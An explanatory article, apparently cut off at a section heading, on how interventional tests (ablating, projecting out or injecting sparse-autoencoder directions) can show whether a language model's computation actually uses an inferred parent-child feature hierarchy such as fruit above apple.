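# Interventional tests of whether a network's computation uses an inferred feature hierarchy

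## What a feature hierarchy is and what it would mean for a network to use it

A feature hierarchy arranges the concepts inside a neural network from broad to narrow, such as *fruit* above *apple* and *banana*. Researchers who study the internals of language models often obtain such hierarchies when they break a network's internal activity into many small components. One component responds to every kind of fruit, for example, while others respond only to particular fruits. The hierarchy may reflect how the network computes, or only the fact that every apple is a fruit, so the two components tend to be active together. In interventional tests, researchers try to distinguish these possibilities by adding or removing the fruit or apple component and measuring what changes later in the network.

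### Activations, latents and directions

Most current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, that is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer takes a linear projection of the vector as input and adds its output back to the vector, and layers pass information to each other only in this way. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. After "An apple is a kind of", a competent model gives "fruit" a high logit.

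The residual stream has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, and single entries rarely correspond to single concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed vectors that are present in the activation, with varying strength, whenever a concept is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the idea that concepts are directions as an approximation that holds in some settings, and lists counterexamples. Most work on hierarchies assumes that concepts are directions.

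A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions. It is a small second network, which researchers train on a large collection of activation vectors from one place in the model. For an activation h it computes a list of strengths f and then rebuilds the activation from them:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets negative values to zero. Each entry of f is a latent, and its column of W_dec is its decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when active. f usually has several times as many entries as h. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus λ times a penalty on the active latents, so that only a few latents are active on each token. On the word "apple" in a recipe, a fruit latent and an apple latent might both be active.

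That objective does not measure any effect on the rest of the network. Two directions that improve the reconstruction equally count equally, even if later layers respond strongly to one and not at all to the other. For this reason, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) warned in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that SAEs may capture the structure of the dataset more than that of the computation. They instead trained the SAE to minimize how much its reconstruction changes the model's output probabilities. The standard method is still to train on reconstruction plus a sparsity penalty.

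### Parents, children and activation coverage

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) defines one feature as the parent of another if it must fire whenever the other does. *Fruit* is the parent of *apple* because every apple is a fruit. This implication runs only one way, since a banana activates *fruit* but not *apple*.

Learned latents are noisy, so in practice researchers replace the strict implication with a proportion. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, call it activation coverage:

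coverage = (tokens on which parent and child both fire) / (tokens on which the child fires)

If an apple latent fires on 1,000 tokens and a fruit latent fires on 970 of those tokens, the coverage is 0.97. A pair counts as parent and child if its coverage exceeds a chosen threshold.

The criterion accepts some unrelated pairs. Cao and colleagues found that a latent they could not interpret, which fired on about a fifth of all test tokens, had perfect coverage of most of the interpretable latents in the dictionary. The criterion also identified a more selective latent, for words such as "today" and "morning", as the parent of two narrower time latents and of one for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", on which the time latent happened to be weakly active. They concluded that coverage is necessary but not sufficient, and added a second requirement, that the decoder directions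 of both parent and child point towards the child's concept. This excludes the political pair, but the test still uses only activations and decoder directions and does not examine any later layer.

Coverage is not even necessary for a parent-child relation when the pair consists of latents rather than concepts. A fruit latent sometimes does not activate on apples because the apple latent's direction already contains the fruit content, a failure that Chanin and colleagues call absorption. Coverage is then zero even though fruit is the parent concept of apple.

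A hierarchy is post-hoc when researchers infer the links from a dictionary trained without them. It is imposed when the SAE's architecture or training loss builds the links in. For example, Cao and colleagues' own SAE assigns each child a parent and blocks the child from firing unless that parent fires. This guarantees complete coverage, so the coverage is not evidence about the network. High coverage in a post-hoc hierarchy is a finding, but only about which latents fire together.

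### Encoded information and used information

Well before anyone trained SAEs on language models, researchers had trouble telling whether a network uses the information its activations contain. In the late 2010s many of them trained probes, simple classifiers that predict some property of the text, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations encode the property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) objected that this does not show that the model uses the property. They proposed removing the property from the activations, which should damage the model's performance if the model relies on it.

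They ran the test on BERT, a model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear classifier for the property, projected the directions it relied on out of the activations, and trained a new classifier on what remained. They repeated this until no classifier did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words.

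A probe predicted with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing, but deleting that information from the network's representations did not reduce word-prediction accuracy (94.00% before, 94.21% after). A probe for coarse part of speech reached 92%, and deleting that information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.65%, so most of the loss came from the particular directions removed rather than their number. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much deletion reduced word-prediction accuracy.

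The phrase result applies only to activations late in the network, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries. When BERT had to guess a hidden word instead of a visible one, deleting phrase-start information had a small effect. It lowered performance by 0.8 points, compared with about 0.25 for deleting random directions. A claim that a feature is used should therefore specify what uses it and for which task. We call what uses it a *reader*, meaning any later part of the network, or any output logit, that responds to the activation in question.

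Deletion can also remove more than the targeted feature. To remove grammatical dependency labels, the procedure deleted 738 directions, after which BERT predicted only 7% of words correctly, but deleting 738 random directions also lowered its accuracy to 12%. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original removal method with two more precise ones. Deleting random directions did more harm than deleting the targeted ones in two of three cases with the original method, and in none with the more precise methods.

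Elazar and colleagues used a form of ablation, in which the researcher removes something from the activation, lets the network finish its computation, and measures the change. There are two common ways to do this with an SAE. One is to set a latent's strength to zero, which subtracts that latent's contribution. The researcher usually adds back the SAE's reconstruction error so that nothing else changes. The other is to project a direction v of length one out of the activation, replacing h with h − (v·h)v. This removes everything along v, whichever latents contributed it, so projecting out the fruit direction also removes the fruit content from the apple latent's contribution.

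In injection, or steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, replacing h with h + βv. For example, the researcher might do this in a sentence about hammers and check whether the logit for "fruit" rises. Barez and colleagues count a successful injection as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of the mechanism, because the added vector may act on several features at once or produce its effect by an unintended route.

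What an SAE latent fires on often doesn't match its effect on the output. For example, a latent that fires on every mention of fruit may do little to promote words about fruit. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored latents on how well they capture patterns in the input and on whether they have an intelligible effect on the output, and found that few score high on both.

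Hierarchical relations show a similar gap. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) extracted directions for the parent categories of organisms. In Qwen3 14B, these directions identified the right parent in 80% of cases, but edits along them moved the model's prediction to the intended new parent in only 12%. For the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 90% and 65%. Qwen3 14B may still use the relation despite its low figure, since the directions that best decode a category may be the wrong ones to edit.

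### Two readings of the same tree

Suppose an SAE has produced the tree with fruit above apple and banana. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, whose example of a family is also fruit, write each child direction as a common part plus a part of its own:

u_apple = v + α r_apple

u_banana = v + α r_banana

Here v is the shared component, the r vectors are perpendicular to v and to each other, and α sets the size of the individual part. The term α r_apple is the child residual, which is what remains of the apple direction after the shared component is removed.

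If the network uses the tree in its computation, later layers respond separately to v and to the residuals. One component raises the logits of "fruit" and "ripe" whenever v is present, whatever the fruit, and another uses the residuals to determine whether "cider" or "peel" gets the higher logit.

The alternative is statistical: the tree summarises which things occur together and how the SAE's penalty prices activity. Zhang and colleagues' calculation shows how far the price alone can go. Let k children be active at once, as in a list of fruits. An SAE can represent them with k child latents, reconstructing perfectly at a sparsity cost of λk. Or it can use a single latent along v, at a cost of λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k. The single latent is the cheaper option once λ reaches α²k/(k − 1). With two fruits and α² = 0.25 the threshold is 0.5. At λ = 0.6 the child latents cost 1.2 and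 the fruit latent 1.1; at λ = 0.4 the figures are 0.8 and 0.9, and the preference reverses. The activations are the same in both cases, and the number that decides is a training setting that the researcher picks. (The comparison covers only these two pure strategies, and trained dictionaries can mix them.)

Co-occurrence has a similar effect. Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial activations built from four perpendicular directions, with no network downstream. When the four directions fired independently, the SAE recovered each one. They then changed only the firing pattern, so that the second direction never fired without the first, and the latent for the second came to represent the sum of the two directions.

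A dictionary can also miss structure that the network does use. The Apollo Research post *activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes "features of the activations" from "features of the model". Its example is a network that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and whose later layers read colour and shape independently. An SAE with four latents will learn one for each combination, because then each object activates only one latent, whereas separate colour and shape latents would require two. Similarly, an SAE might learn latents for apple and banana but none for fruit, even though later layers respond to what the two have in common.

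A small example shows why activation data cannot determine whether a network uses a feature hierarchy. Let α = 1, and let v, r_apple and r_banana have length one. Suppose two networks have identical early layers, so that in both the activation h is v + r_apple on "apple", v + r_banana on "banana" and zero on "hammer". The networks differ only in how they compute the logit for "fruit". Network A uses v·h, the amount of the shared component, while network B uses r_apple·h + r_banana·h, the sum of the amounts of the two residuals.

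| Activation | "fruit" logit, network A | "fruit" logit, network B |
|---|---|---|
| "apple" | 1 | 1 |
| "banana" | 1 | 1 |
| "hammer" | 0 | 0 |
| "apple" with v projected out | 0 | 1 |
| "hammer" with v added | 1 | 0 |

Networks A and B have the same activations, so an SAE trained on them gives the same latents, coverage and tree for both networks, and probes perform equally well on both. The outputs also agree on every ordinary input. Only the interventions, in the last two rows, distinguish the networks. The fruit latent in network B corresponds to a real component of the activations, since v is present on every fruit, but that component has no effect on this logit.

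A reader can also fall between these extremes. For example, the logit (u_apple + u_banana)·h / 3 responds to the whole apple and banana directions, and it also gives 1 on both fruits and 0 on the hammer. Projecting v out of "apple" lowers it to one third, and adding v to "hammer" raises it to two thirds. A single network may contain all three kinds of reader for the same activation, and it would then use the fruit hierarchy at some points but not others.

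## What adding or removing a parent direction can show

The comparison of networks A and B assumed that the researcher knows the shared component v exactly. A trained dictionary gives only decoder directions, and the direction of an apple latent usually contains some of the fruit direction. Injecting the apple direction therefore injects fruit content, and setting a separate fruit latent to zero can leave fruit content in the apple latent. The researcher has to separate the parent's part of the child direction from the rest before an edit can show anything about a hierarchy.

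### Child directions contain the parent

Zhang and colleagues give v and r length one in their model, so a child direction u = v + αr has length √(1 + α²), which is 1.118 when α = 0.5. Dividing by that length gives the unit child direction

û = 0.894v + 0.447r

Suppose one reader computes v·h, the amount of the shared component in the activation h, and another computes (r_apple − r_banana)·h, which is high for apples and low for bananas. Adding one unit of each direction changes their outputs as follows.

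| Direction added | Shared reader, v·h | Contrast reader, (r_apple − r_banana)·h |
|---|---|---|
| v | 1 | 0 |
| û_apple | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| û_banana | 0.894 | −0.447 |
| r_apple | 0 | 1 |

Adding the apple direction moves the shared reader 89% as much as adding the parent direction does, although that reader uses nothing specific to apples. Adding the apple residual alone does not move it. The 89% figure depends on α and falls to 45% at α = 2, when most of the child direction is residual. If the researcher adds u without scaling it to length one, the parent and child affect this reader equally for any α.

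Similar effects from a parent and a child direction therefore leave open whether the child residual matters at all. Zhang and colleagues found equal effects in Pythia-160m, a small language model, and concluded that a finer analysis needs orthogonalised edits. To orthogonalise, the researcher takes the parent and child decoder directions d_p and d_c, both of length one, and subtracts from the child its projection on the parent:

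r = d_c − (d_c·d_p)d_p

The parent edit then uses d_p and the child edit uses r.

Removal has the same problem. If the activation on the word "banana" is v + 0.5r_banana, projecting out the unit apple direction leaves 0.2v + 0.5r_banana − 0.4r_apple, which removes 80% of the fruit component. The "fruit" logit might then fall sharply, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network uses apple-specific information when it processes bananas. Projecting out r_apple instead leaves the banana activation unchanged.

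The size of the edit also affects the comparison. On a natural "apple" activation with α = 0.5, the residual is half as long as the shared component. Injecting both at length one doubles the residual's usual weight relative to the shared component, but injecting them at their natural lengths makes the residual look weak only because it is shorter. A fair comparison would report results at both unit and natural lengths.

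### Removing a latent and removing a direction

Two dictionaries can reconstruct an activation identically and still disagree about how much of it belongs to the parent latent. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, use this fact to move parent content out of child latents during training. Write the child direction as d_c = δd_p + r, where δ is the amount of the parent direction it contains. If the parent has strength z_p and the child z_c, their joint contribution is

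z_c d_c + z_p d_p = z_c r + (z_p + δz_c)d_p

The left side describes a dictionary whose child latent carries parent content, while the right side describes one whose child latent has only the residual and whose parent latent has a higher strength to make up for the missing parent content.

Let z_p = 1, z_c = 2 and δ = 0.8, with r perpendicular to d_p. Both sides equal 2.6d_p + 2r. Suppose the "fruit" logit is d_p·h.

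| | Child carries parent content | Child carries only the residual |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the parent latent | 1 | 2.6 |
| Fall in "fruit" logit, parent latent set to zero | 1 | 2.6 |
| Fall in "fruit" logit, child latent set to zero | 1.6 | 0 |
| Fall in "fruit" logit, d_p projected out | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Both columns describe the same network and activation, and differ only in how each dictionary divides the activation among its latents. Yet in the first column, the child latent appears to matter more for "fruit" than the parent does. With complete absorption (z_p = 0), ablating the parent latent in the first dictionary would have no effect. A weak ablation effect may therefore mean that the network does not use the parent feature, or that the child latents carry the parent's content.

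Projecting out d_p gives the same result in both cases, but it also removes anything that unrelated latents contribute along d_p. The projection must also be exact. Shen and colleagues fit δ with a penalty that shrinks it slightly, which suits training but leaves some parent content in r. With a penalty weight of 0.1, an overlap of 0.8 gives δ = 0.73, leaving a component of 0.07 along the parent direction in r.

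Researchers can check how much an ablation result depends on a particular SAE by training a second one on the same layer from a different random seed. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) does this for an image encoder. It ablates a latent, ablates its match in the second SAE, and compares the two changes in the encoder's output. The match passes if the two changes differ by at most half the size of the first. The parent ablations in the table would fail, since their effects are 1 and 2.6. The paper also tests combinations of several latents as matches, because the second SAE may use several latents to represent what the first represents with one.

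### When joint effects add up

Suppose a logit is linear in the activation h, equal to w·h plus a constant. If h contains an amount a of v and an amount b of r_apple, removing the v component lowers the logit by a(w·v), removing the r_apple component lowers it by b(w·r_apple), and removing both lowers it by the sum. The effects add in this way for any two directions, including v + r_apple and v − r_apple, which have no interpretation as parent and child. Because the logit depends only on the activation's component along w, its response gives no reason to describe the activation with a tree.

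If some outputs respond only to v and others mainly to the residuals, that can be a reason to split the space into v and the residuals, because a different split would mix the two groups of outputs.

Interactions between the directions would also be informative. Suppose a later neuron computes max(0, a + b − 1), with a = 1 and b = 0.5 on "apple", so its value is 0.5. Removing v, r_apple or both sets the value to zero. If the effects were additive, removing both would lower the value by 1, but it falls by only 0.5 because the neuron needs both components to be active. To count as evidence for a hierarchy, an interaction should also be asymmetric, meaning that the apple residual loses its effect when v is absent, while v keeps its effect on "fruit" when the residual is absent.

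Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how well a sum of single-latent effects predicts the effect of removing several latents at once in language models. For each prompt, they took the 16 most strongly active latents, removed random subsets of them, and recorded an output such as the preference for a singular or plural verb. They fitted the sum to 256 of these subsets and tested it on another 128. Their main measure is the share of the output's variation that the sum fails to explain, which they prove is zero whenever the rest of the network acts linearly on the edited activations.

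The sum of single effects left some variation unexplained in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, though the unexplained share was often small. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the share was about 0.022, so the sum explained almost 98% of the variation. Adding terms for pairs of latents improved predictions in all 18 combinations that Ma and colleagues tested, and raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs from 0.978 to 0.996.

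Ma and colleagues also replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures that span the same space and have the same total. The unexplained share rose in all 18 combinations, reaching 0.120 for verb agreement in Mistral-7B. This is evidence that the SAE's directions suit the later computation better than arbitrary directions do. The test could not have shown this in a purely linear network. The result is not yet evidence about hierarchies, because they chose latents by activation strength rather than by family. A hierarchical version of the test would compare parent-and-residual directions with other mixtures inside the same family's space.

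Removing a component can also have little effect even when the network uses it, because other components can compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three attention heads (components that copy information between tokens) are mainly responsible for producing the right name, and other heads act as backups. The intact model prefers the right name by a margin of 2.57. Removing the three main heads lowered the margin by only 0.28. Removing all eleven heads, main and backup, lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 expected from adding up the effects of removing each head alone. For eleven randomly chosen heads, the joint effect roughly matched the sum.

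Those edits were to heads, but the lesson also applies to directions. If the network can recompute fruit content in a later layer, or stores a second copy elsewhere, projecting v out once may change little even though the network normally relies on it. A researcher who finds no effect should remove v at several layers at once before concluding that the network doesn't use it.

### What real use of the hierarchy predicts

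A network that uses the fruit hierarchy should behave in four ways that one which merely represents correlated fruits need not:

1. Adding or removing the parent direction changes outputs that all fruits share, such as "fruit" and "ripe", and leaves differences between fruits, such as the logit of "apple" minus that of "banana", roughly unchanged.
2. Adding or removing a child residual changes those differences and leaves the shared outputs roughly unchanged.
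3. A parent direction computed in the same way from a false family, such as hammer, Tuesday, jealousy and Portugal, does not produce this pattern.
4. Removing the parent direction from ordinary text about fruit damages predictions that depend on the category.

The first prediction can hold by construction. A common way to estimate v is to average the child directions. With apple and banana at α = 0.5, the average is v + 0.25r_apple + 0.25r_banana. Its dot product with r_apple − r_banana is zero, so injecting it leaves the apple–banana contrast reader unchanged however the network uses the directions. The contrast between apple and pear, which was not in the average, does change, by 0.25. A real test therefore measures contrasts among fruits left out of the average, or takes the parent direction from its own separate latent.

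False families matter because the average of any group of directions resembles each member. If the four latents in the false family are perpendicular, their average, scaled to length one, has a dot product of 0.5 with each of them. Injecting it moves a reader tuned to any one member half as much as injecting that member's own direction does. For four fruits with α = 0.5, the dot product is 0.92. A shared effect is therefore evidence only to the extent that it exceeds the effect of a false family of the same size. Zhang and colleagues made false families by replacing each family's children with children from other families, but they used them to test the dictionary's geometry rather than the effects of interventions.

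The predictions about injection concern whether adding the direction is sufficient to produce the effect. The fourth prediction concerns whether the direction is necessary on natural inputs, and it can fail while the others hold. For example, adding a direction might always make "fruit" more likely, even though on real sentences the network gets "fruit" from the words "apple" and "banana" without using that direction. The control for removal should subtract a random vector of the same length as the one that the parent edit removed. Projecting out a random direction is not a fair control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, that direction barely overlaps a given activation, so very little is removed.

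### Where to measure the effect

After editing a parent direction, a researcher can look for effects on the children in three places, which give very different kinds of evidence.

The quickest check is to pass the edited activation back through the same SAE's encoder and see which child latents respond. Adding βd_p changes the input to child latent c by β(w_c·d_p), where w_c is the latent's row of the encoder matrix. For a given β, this change depends only on the encoder and the parent direction, because no later layer has run. Zhang and colleagues found a median cosine of 0.94 between the encoder and decoder directions of the Pythia latents they examined, so an encoder row often points nearly the same way as the child direction. In the example with α = 0.5, injecting v would raise the input to every fruit latent by roughly 0.89β in both networks, even though B's "fruit" logit does not depend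 on v.

TopK SAEs complicate the result further because they keep only the k strongest latents on each token. A large parent injection can therefore push a child latent out of the selected set without removing any of the child's content from the activation. Re-encoding is still useful for checking the edit, for instance whether the fruit latent is now inactive, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the network uses the hierarchy.

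Latents at later layers are better evidence because attention and other computation lie between them and the edit. But the residual stream carries the injected vector βd_p forward unless a layer cancels it, so a later latent with an encoder row close to d_p will rise even if no layer has responded to the edit. To correct for this, one can subtract βd_p from the later activation before encoding it and compare the result with the unedited run, or measure the outputs of the intervening layers instead of the residual stream.

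Output logits are closest to behaviour. They don't require a second dictionary, and the researcher can use them to compute both quantities in the predictions, shared outputs and contrasts between children. Probabilities are less suitable because they must sum to one, so raising the logit of "fruit" lowers the probabilities of "apple" and "banana" even if their logits don't change.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, set out a general way to measure such effects. They treat each latent as a node in the network's computation and define its indirect effect on an output measure m as

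IE = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

Here a is the latent's strength, and a_patch is its strength on a contrasting text. The "do" means the researcher sets the strength by hand and lets the rest of the network run. For example, if x_clean is "The teacher", the contrasting text is "The teachers", and m is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is", then a latent for plural nouns should have a large positive effect. When there is no contrasting text, Marks and colleagues set the strength to zero.

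Running the network once for every latent would be slow, so the effects are estimated from gradients. The simplest estimate multiplies the gradient of the metric m with respect to the latent by the change in the latent's strength. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all latents together, but it underestimates effects in early parts of the network. A more accurate version averages the gradient at ten points between the latent's original and changed strengths.

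When Marks and colleagues ablate a latent, they retain the SAE's reconstruction error, ε = h − ĥ. The 2024 version of their paper put this error at 1–15% of the variance in the activation for their SAEs for Pythia-70M, an even smaller model. Running the network on the ablated reconstruction alone and comparing it with the untouched network would mix the latent's effect with the unrelated effect of losing ε. Removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupted the models they studied. Retaining ε is a drawback in hierarchical tests, however, because any part of the fruit direction that the dictionary has failed to learn stays in ε and survives the ablation.

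On subject–verb agreement, about 100 latents and error terms explained most of the performance of Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so for the larger Gemma-2-2B. Explaining half of the performance with individual neurons took about 1,500 in Pythia-70M and about 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. Ablating only a few of the selected latents destroyed the models' performance on the task. Unlike coverage, such circuits can identify latents that matter. They do not by themselves separate a parent from its children, because the indirect effect of an apple latent includes the effect of the parent direction v contained in its own direction.

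### Activation evidence and measured effects

Four studies from 2026 compare what interventions show about a latent's importance with what can be inferred from when it fires, and the gap is large.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested four pairs of language models and SAEs on tasks such as naming a country's language. They regressed the log probability of the correct answer on how strongly the activation pointed along a latent's direction at the last token. They then added that direction and compared the actual change in log probability with the changes predicted by the regression and the gradient.

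For latents that a statistical test had linked to the task, the gradient's prediction was typically only 2.8–4.6% as large as the regression's, depending on the model. The effects of small injections matched the gradient's predictions almost exactly. When Guo and colleagues set single latents to zero, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91–97% of cases, and the regression in 17–35%. The regression scored poorly partly because it covers only the last token, while many latents act at earlier ones. It predicts no change for those latents, which Guo and colleagues count as an error.

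One prompt shows what this means for choosing latents. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Setting the latent that the statistical test ranked first to zero barely changed that, though the edit to the activation was four times larger than for the latent ranked 23rd. Setting the 23rd to zero raised the probability to 0.403. (Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the overall results.)

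They also prove a general version of the point about networks A and B. Natural inputs only show how a network responds to combinations of directions that occur naturally. If an edit leaves the space spanned by the differences between natural activations, data on natural activations and outputs alone cannot determine the size of its effect, or even its sign. Adding v in the earlier example is such an edit, because no combination of the differences between the activations there gives v alone. Parent directions are especially likely to have this problem, because fruit only appears in text as a particular fruit or as the word "fruit".

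A gradient predicts the effect of small edits but becomes unreliable for large ones. When Guo and colleagues injected a latent at five times its maximum observed strength, the actual effect per unit differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half in most cases. Results from strong steering may therefore reflect network responses that ordinary text never produces.

The effect of a latent also varies with context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent from Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 contexts and recorded the change in all output logits each time. To isolate the latent's contribution, they compared the ablated reconstruction with the full reconstruction, so the SAE's error was absent from both. Removing the latent always changes the activation in the same direction, −d scaled by the latent's strength,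 but later layers can turn that edit into different changes at the output.

Hoang and colleagues found few latents that always pushed the logits in one direction. Among latents they selected for their role in changing which country the model associates with a city, the counts were 5 of 7,715 in one SAE, 14 of 1,167 in a second and 6 of 1,750 in a third. For tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, the count was 3 of 239. Of the rest, 74 had diffuse effects and 159 fitted none of the patterns they tested for.

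The copying latents affected accuracy in a task where the model had to give the label that earlier examples attached to certain words. Zeroing nine of them together, with the SAE's error retained, cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on prompts the model had previously got right. Zeroing nine other latents of similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. A latent that helps copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another can be important in both while changing different logits. A test of a parent direction should therefore score the relevant category word and contrasts within each prompt before averaging. Averaging whole logit changes first could hide a consistent role.

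In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) looked for latents that never fire for a known feature even though their decoder directions match it. The study uses a toy network that squeezes 32 artificial features into eight dimensions, so the true directions are available for comparison. Bal trained a good SAE and a deliberately poor one on the network's activations, then tested the best-matching latent for each of the 22 features that the network represented well. In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 latents never fired when their feature was present, but many of these were weak matches. In a repeat run that counted only matches with a cosine of at least 0.90, 3 of 18 never fired. More surprisingly, 2 of the 22 latents in the good SAE never fired for their feature despite cosines above 0.999.

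Those two failures occurred because the toy network had stored pairs of features in opposite directions along one line. The SAE learned a single latent for each line, and since latent strengths cannot be negative, it fired for only one feature in the pair. Ablating the latent when the other feature was active did nothing. But injecting its decoder direction with a negative sign raised that other feature's output more than 200 times as much as the average of the remaining outputs. Bal found in an early version of the code that injecting the direction with the wrong sign can produce an effect of exactly zero, because the toy network's output cannot go below zero.

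This matters for parent directions from principal component analysis, which finds the main axis of variation in a set of vectors, because the sign of that axis is arbitrary. A researcher must fix the sign on separate data before injecting the direction, and check that a parent latent fires on the test inputs before treating an ablation with no effect as evidence. The problem of latents not firing also seems to occur outside toy networks, though the evidence is limited. In an SAE for GPT-2 small, seven of 83 concepts had a matching latent above a looser threshold, and one of those seven latents never fired.

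A strongly active feature isn't necessarily important either. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. The hierarchy in the network's name refers to these states, one of which is updated more slowly than the other, not to broad and narrow features. Probes could read properties such as broken Sudoku rules from the states with about 88% accuracy, but projecting out the probes' directions changed performance about as little as projecting out random directions.

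They then trained SAEs on the states and compared zeroing the 50 most strongly active latents with zeroing 50 random ones. The Sudoku figures are changes in the share of correct cells, and the maze figure is the change in the share of valid paths.

| Puzzle and model | Top 50 latents | Random 50 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, released model | −3.63 points | −3.40 points |
| Maze, released model | −2.99 points | −3.35 points |
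| Sudoku, retrained with gradients through more of the updates | −29.64 points | −29.63 points |

None of the differences between the two columns is statistically significant. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the network spreads its computation over many directions, but the SAE's reconstruction error could also explain the results. As they describe their procedure, they replace the state with the SAE's ablated reconstruction and compare against the untouched network, so the losses may include this error, which Marks and colleagues add back. Random latents are often inactive, and zeroing an inactive latent changes nothing, yet zeroing 50 random latents lowered the retrained network's performance by almost 30 points. Running the network on the full reconstruction, with no latents zeroed, would show how much of that loss comes from the SAE's error.

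## Hierarchical directions in the output layer and their explanation by word statistics

A direction for *animal* should raise the logits of all animal words without changing the relative probabilities of mammal and bird words. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) define a concept direction by this behaviour and derive from it how parent and child directions must be arranged. Their theory covers only the last step of a language model, where the final activation is multiplied by the unembedding matrix to produce the output logits.

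### A direction defined by its effects

Let h be the final activation and γ(y) the unembedding vector of token y. The logit of y is h·γ(y), so adding a vector ℓ to h changes that logit by ℓ·γ(y), regardless of the input text.

By Park and colleagues' definition, ℓ_animal represents *animal* if adding any positive multiple of it makes an animal word more likely and changes nothing else. Adding it must not affect concepts that can vary freely alongside *animal*, which they call causally separable, or distinctions within the category. If adding it made "dog" more likely relative to "robin", the vector would mix *animal* with *mammal*.

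ℓ_animal must therefore raise the logits of all animal words by the same amount, because otherwise the odds between two of them would change. The logits of all other words must also shift by a common amount, which a suitable choice of origin for the token vectors makes zero.

Whether two such vectors are perpendicular depends on the coordinates, and the model's outputs do not determine those. One can multiply every token vector by an invertible matrix and compensate in the activations, and every probability stays the same while the angles change. Park and colleagues pick coordinates in which causally separable concepts, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it describes, have perpendicular directions. They call the dot product in these coordinates the causal inner product. In practice they estimate it by whitening the unembedding vectors:

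g(y) = Σ^(−1/2)(γ(y) − μ)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. After whitening, these vectors vary equally in all directions. In the theory, a vector in these coordinates that changes a concept when added to the activation also measures that concept in a dot product.

### Animal, mammal and bird

Suppose *animal* and *mammal* both have vectors that satisfy the definition. Adding ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal then changes all mammal words by one amount, all other animal words by another, and everything else by zero. The difference is therefore the direction for "mammal rather than some other animal". Adding ℓ_animal must not affect that distinction, and since the difference vector also measures it,

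ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

The same holds for *bird*, and subtracting the two equations gives ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_bird) = 0. The parent direction is perpendicular to the difference between each child and the parent, and also to the difference between the two children.

Let ℓ_animal = (1, 0, 0), ℓ_mammal = (1, 1, 0) and ℓ_bird = (1, 0, 1), and let the word vectors be dog = (1, 1, −1), robin = (1, −1, 1), frog = (1, −1, −1) and hammer = (0, 0, 0). Adding each direction changes the logits as follows.

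| Direction added | dog | robin | frog | hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ_animal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ℓ_mammal | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| ℓ_mammal − ℓ_bird | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

This is the shared component and child residual from the fruit example, with ℓ_animal as v and ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal as the residual.

The table does not depend on the right angles. Replacing each word vector (a, b, c) with (a, a + b, c) and each direction (p, q, r) with (p − q, q, r) leaves every dot product, and so every entry in the table, unchanged. But ℓ_mammal becomes (0, 1, 0), and the cosine between ℓ_animal and ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal changes from 0 to −0.71. The effects on the logits are a property of the network, while the right angle also depends on the choice of inner product. Park and colleagues found that the cosines in a real model were no longer close to zero when the vectors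 were centred but not whitened.

### Measurements in Gemma and LLaMA

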